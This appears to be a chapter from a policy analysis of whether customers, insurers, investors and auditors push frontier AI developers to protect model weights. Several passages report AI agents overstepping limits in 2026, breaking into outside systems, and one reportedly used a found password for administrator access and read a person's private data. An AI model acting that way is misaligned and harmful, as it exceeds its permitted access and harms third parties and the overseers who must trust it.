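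Many customers also want a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The seller decides which part of its business the certificate covers, and must state which of the standard's 93 controls it applies. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check every year. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages AI. Anthropic obtained a certificate under it in January 2025.

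SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits catch ordinary failures, some of which also endanger model weights. For example, a thief could use an account left open after an employee leaves. But neither standard specifies which attackers a company must be able to stop. An auditor can confirm that managers review access to a server every quarter without learning whether a foreign intelligence service could bribe someone on the access list. A company can also limit the audit to the service its customers use and exclude the network where it trains its next model. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore satisfy thousands of corporate buyers even though their security is reportedly no higher than SL3.

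Customers can gain some further protection by negotiating contracts that provide for prompt notice of breaches, limits on the use of their data, and compensation. Sellers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees, so a customer that pays $2 million a year could recover at most about $2 million. If the seller's model weights were stolen, the customer might have no loss to claim.

European banks have more power over their suppliers than most buyers do. Since January 2025, an EU regulation has required contracts for technology that supports a bank's critical functions to include the right to inspect and audit the supplier. A group of banks could share one inspection and gain more access to an AI developer than any American agency has had. But the regulation is meant to keep banks running and their data safe, so the banks' inspectors would have little reason to examine a developer's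 research network.

### What insurers check and what they pay for

An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it, but in practice insurers were slow to do either. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined documents that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Many insurers charged a simple flat rate. Others adjusted the price for a company's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated insurers used the company's answers about its security controls. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore (2020) likewise doubted that insurers had done much to improve their customers' defenses.

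Heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021 led many insurers to refuse cover to companies without multifactor authentication, which gave those companies an immediate reason to install it. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared security questionnaires with claims and found that companies that had hardened their systems were nearly six times less likely to suffer an incident. As with the British figures on Cyber Essentials, part of the difference may arise because these companies are also more careful in other ways.

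Insurance can also weaken the incentive to invest in security. Suppose the developer in the worked example buys a policy that pays $500 million after a breach, at a premium that does not depend on its security. Its own loss falls from $5 billion to $4.5 billion, and its best level of security spending falls from $174 million to about $162 million. If the insurer priced the risk exactly, spending would return to $174 million but go no higher, because the discount for better security would only replace the incentive that the policy removed. To raise spending further, the insurer would have to know something about attacks that the developer does not, or cover harm to outsiders that the developer could not otherwise pay for.

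Insurers currently have little reason to ask how an AI developer stores its model weights. A typical cyber policy pays for investigators, lawyers, repairs and lost business but excludes the value of stolen intellectual property, so the insurer loses little when a thief copies the weights. Insurers also have no confirmed theft of weights from a frontier developer to learn from.

Insurance cover for harm caused by AI narrowed in 2025 and 2026. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed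 the figure. The full $300 million would cover only 1.5% of the $20 billion in outside losses assumed in the worked example.

Some specialist firms chose instead to insure against AI failures. Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 that pay when an AI tool performs badly, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combined insurance with its own standard and tests for AI agents. Their customers are mostly businesses that use or sell AI tools, and the policies cover those tools' mistakes. The policies could still encourage better testing of agents, which matters after the break-ins of 2026.

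CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident may be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. Lawyers have good reason to include such a warning in a prospectus, but it is consistent with the small amount of cover that OpenAI reportedly found. An insurance exclusion that applies equally to all AI companies also gives none of them a reason to improve their security.

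Liability law could give insurers a stronger interest in AI developers' security. If courts made developers pay for the damage that thieves did with stolen models, an insurer would want to inspect how the model weights were stored before issuing a policy. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of liability cover for each reactor site and contribute to a shared fund for larger accidents, and their insurers send engineers to inspect the plants. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for AI liability rules in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

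### How investors react to breaches

Economists measure investors' reactions with event studies, which compare a company's share price in the days around an announcement with the price that the wider market's movement would predict. In *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (2004), Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their value within two days of announcing a breach. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). A 2.1% fall from that value would be about $20 billion. In the worked example, a developer that stood to lose that much would spend $397 million on security unprompted.

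Later research gives reason to doubt that a theft of weights would cause such a fall. *What Is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) found that attacks harmed companies only when the attackers took consumers' financial information, which a spy who copies model weights does not take. But weights are worth much more to their owner than most stolen files, so investors might react differently to their theft.

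Investors also need to know about a theft before they can respond to it. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) found that share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when investors discovered an attack that the company had withheld, compared with about 0.7% for attacks that companies disclosed themselves. Companies may have withheld the worst attacks, so part of the gap may reflect the severity of the attacks rather than a penalty for secrecy. The gap still suggests that a company has reason to conceal a serious theft only if it expects the secret to last. An AI company might expect that, because copying a model may leave no trace.

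Rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 require listed companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The attorney general can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety. Companies must also describe in each annual report how they manage cyber risk. Banking associations asked the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the four-day rule, arguing among other things that early disclosure can help attackers.

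The SEC's materiality test concerns investors' financial interests, so a company could decide that a theft by an intelligence service was immaterial if it expected to lose no sales. The rule is also poorly suited to the agents' break-ins of 2026, because it covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems and information, and the agents broke into systems belonging to others.

Companies that overstate their security can face lawsuits. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds in 2023 after Russian hackers used its product to enter government networks. A judge dismissed most of the case but let a claim about the security statement on the company's website go forward. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025. Shareholders can still sue over misleading statements, including those in a prospectus.

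### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of a new base model for over a month to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports. The company warned that such pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. It also said it might stop parts of its development again if its security fell short of new capabilities, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*.

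Anthropic's delay is the clearest public evidence that a frontier developer has accepted a real commercial cost to protect model weights. It counts against the simplest version of the argument that a race leaves no room for precaution. Stock market pressure cannot easily explain the delay because Anthropic was still private, although its managers may have been thinking about the listing.

Anthropic also told investors that four of its models had broken into outside systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read a person's private information. CBS News notes that the theft risks the company named include state-backed hackers and people who might take a job there under a false identity.

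Anthropic's public filing had more risk disclosures than the confidential draft Reuters had seen. The company submitted its first draft on June 1, before it disclosed the break-ins, so they may account for some of the additions. SEC staff also routinely ask companies for more detail before a listing. Investors can use the filing to learn what could go wrong, but not to compare Anthropic's defenses with those of OpenAI or Google.

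### Did the 2026 incidents cost the developers anything?

If private pressure were strong, the developers whose agents broke into other people's systems in 2026 should have lost customers, insurance or investment. Anthropic's sales growth did slow. Mowshowitz reports that its revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third. Together with the first-half revenue of $16.3 billion reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), this implies that revenue had risen nearly 150% from the first quarter to the second, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion.

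On July 30, early in the third quarter, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models. It gave more details in its October prospectus. Other factors better explain the slowdown, though the July disclosure could have cost the company some sales. Mowshowitz points to customers' dislike of several Claude models, a data retention problem with the company's Fable model, and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. He thinks Anthropic did worse than OpenAI that quarter. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so customers punishing developers for such incidents would hardly have switched to OpenAI. A good new model seems to have mattered more to customers than the incidents did, although some may have privately asked for new contract terms.

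Capital remained plentiful after the incidents became public. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in May, before the disclosure, and it raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November with a prospectus that described the incidents. It might have raised more without them, but there is no way to know.

The evidence on insurance is even weaker. The new exclusions were available from January, months before the break-ins, and Anthropic's warning about insurers' capacity was about catastrophes in general. No publicly available figures show whether any developer's premiums rose after July.

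OpenAI did pause some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic tightened its testing. They may have acted because they thought it was right, because they feared regulators, or because they wanted to prevent a worse incident that would drive customers away. Customers could therefore have had some influence without leaving, but the revenue and funding figures show no sign of it.

### Card payments, where private firms enforce security

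In card payments, private companies have enforced a common security standard for two decades. Visa, Mastercard and other card brands formed a council that maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A shop must show its bank that it complies, or risk losing the account it uses to accept cards. Shops that handle the most transactions need an on-site audit. Most others fill in a questionnaire and pass a remote scan. The PCI Security Standards Council's *ASV Resource Guide* (2024) requires these scans at least every three months, performed by a vendor on the council's approved list.

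Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how well those scans work. They built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect, and ordered scans from six vendors, four of them approved. They then fixed only what each vendor demanded and asked for another scan.

All six vendors certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The strictest certified it with 7 of the 29 detectable flaws remaining, and two other approved vendors certified it with 18 remaining. Those two used the same scanning system, although one charged $2,995 a year and the other $495, so the higher price did not buy a stricter test. None of the approved vendors noticed that an attacker could enter database commands through the login form. Some vendors certified the shop even after finding a database open to the internet, which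 should have meant automatic failure.

The researchers also ran a lighter scan of 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. Their experiment did not cover on-site audits, which examine far more, or measure how secure shops would have been without the standard. Vendors may also have improved since.

The shop chooses and pays the scanning vendor, and a lenient vendor saves it repairs. The council tests vendors each year before renewing their approval. But years before the study, Bob Russo, then the council's general manager, told eWEEK that the council had no means of investigating assessors who certified badly protected shops. A vendor could therefore pass the yearly test and risk little by being lenient the rest of the time.

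The card brands have power because they control something every shop needs. Cloud companies are the nearest equivalent for AI developers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing. Those companies could require an outside security test before they hosted a frontier model. They have less reason to do so than the card brands, because card fraud costs the payment system money directly, while a cloud company might lose nothing when a spy copies a customer's weights. They also sell competing models, so a developer could suspect that a demanding test was meant to hold it back.

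### Making audits trustworthy

An audit could let customers and investors reward security that they cannot otherwise see. The auditors would have to report, for instance, that a skilled team spent three months trying to copy the weights using an ordinary employee's account, and failed. Buyers could compare that result across developers, which they cannot do with statements that each developer followed its own policy.

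The best evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that assigned auditors to a random group of plants and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later earned more for accuracy. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and their plants reduced pollution.

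The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the auditor's fee mattered on its own. The security of model weights is also harder to measure than smoke. But the same arrangement would be cheap for a handful of frontier developers. Each could pay into a fund, and an independent body could assign the auditor and order a second team to repeat part of the test. Admitting people the developer had not chosen would add an insider risk, so the body would need to vet them closely.

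Recent American measures take up parts of this.

| | What it requires | When | Who chooses the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Annual outside audit of large frontier developers | From January 1, 2028 | The developer |
| California bill AB 1405 (2025 text) | AI auditors enroll with a state agency | From 2027 | Not addressed for frontier developers |
| White House accord | Outside auditor or evaluator, voluntarily | Signed September 29, 2026; no deadline reported | The developer |

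Illinois has the strongest of these audit requirements. Its law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations, according to Cooley (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a company that meets these thresholds later gets 90 days before the audit duty begins, and that auditors must have technical expertise and assess the developer's internal controls. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give auditors unredacted documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law screens auditors for conflicts of interest and provides for publication of their reports.

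The audit tests whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes publishing and following a safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the subjects the framework must address. The audit can therefore cover a developer's own network, which most federal purchasing rules do not. But the developer writes the framework, so a company that promises modest protection and delivers it could pass. The law would improve security more if it required every framework to meet a set level, such as SL3.

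Under the 2025 text of California's Assembly Bill 1405, auditors would have to enroll with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and people could report auditors' misconduct to the agency. This could deter the kind of leniency found among firms that scan for payment card security. The bill would not by itself give auditors access to any frontier developer's network, because California, like New York, does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

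The White House accord, which Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, is broader and looser. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company commits to internal controls on its models, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method.

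As reported, the controls cover what models can do and whether they break into other systems. That is the right subject after the summer's incidents, but an evaluator could complete the work without checking how the company stores its weights. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards and could add weight security then. They also accepted that Congress might make the steps mandatory. Lau and colleagues report that a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors and would override only weaker state laws. If that version passed, the stricter Illinois requirements would probably survive.

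### Private demand and government purchasing together

The government could give private buyers the common security test they lack, and their purchases could make up for its limited spending power. Mitch and colleagues expect few developers to join an industry certification scheme, because the main penalty for staying out is damage to a company's reputation. A government agency could raise that penalty by buying only from certified developers. Commercial customers could then ask for the same certificate at no extra cost, and insurers could ask about it on their forms.

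The cost becomes manageable if the federal government and Anthropic's customers share it. A $200 million federal contract, paid in full, would supply $60 million of the $153 million in the worked example. If customers covered the other $93 million, they would pay about 0.14% more at the third-quarter rate of sales.

A shared certificate would also increase developers' legal risk from false claims. A developer that misled an agency about how it stores its model weights could face liability under the False Claims Act, and if it repeated the claim in a prospectus, shareholders could sue as well. An outside tester could state the result more plainly than the developer's lawyers would.

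Private and public buyers' interests conflict most over speed. If moving weights to an isolated network delayed a new model and cost Anthropic 1% of one quarter's revenue, the company would lose $168 million in sales, or about $50 million in profit at a 30% margin. That profit is nearly as much as it would earn from the whole $200 million contract. Investors who want growth would tell it to keep the release date.

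Customers' demands for privacy can also weaken defenses against distillation. A company that sends confidential documents to a model wants the developer to delete them quickly, but the developer needs records of past questions to recognize a distiller who spreads the work over thousands of accounts. A government that wanted better defenses would be asking developers to keep records longer, which some of their best commercial customers would resist.

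Government secrecy can also conflict with what a developer needs to tell investors and customers. An intelligence agency may want a developer to keep quiet about an intruder while officials monitor the intruder's activity, but a listed company has four business days to report a material incident unless the attorney general intervenes. If the government's security standard were classified, a developer could meet it and still be unable to show customers or investors what it had achieved.

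Investors also learn from how the government chooses suppliers. Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the company's risks, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. After Anthropic's exclusion over its terms of use, a shareholder who wanted to protect a developer's federal sales would have more reason to ask about the developer's relations with the Pentagon than about how securely it stores its model weights.
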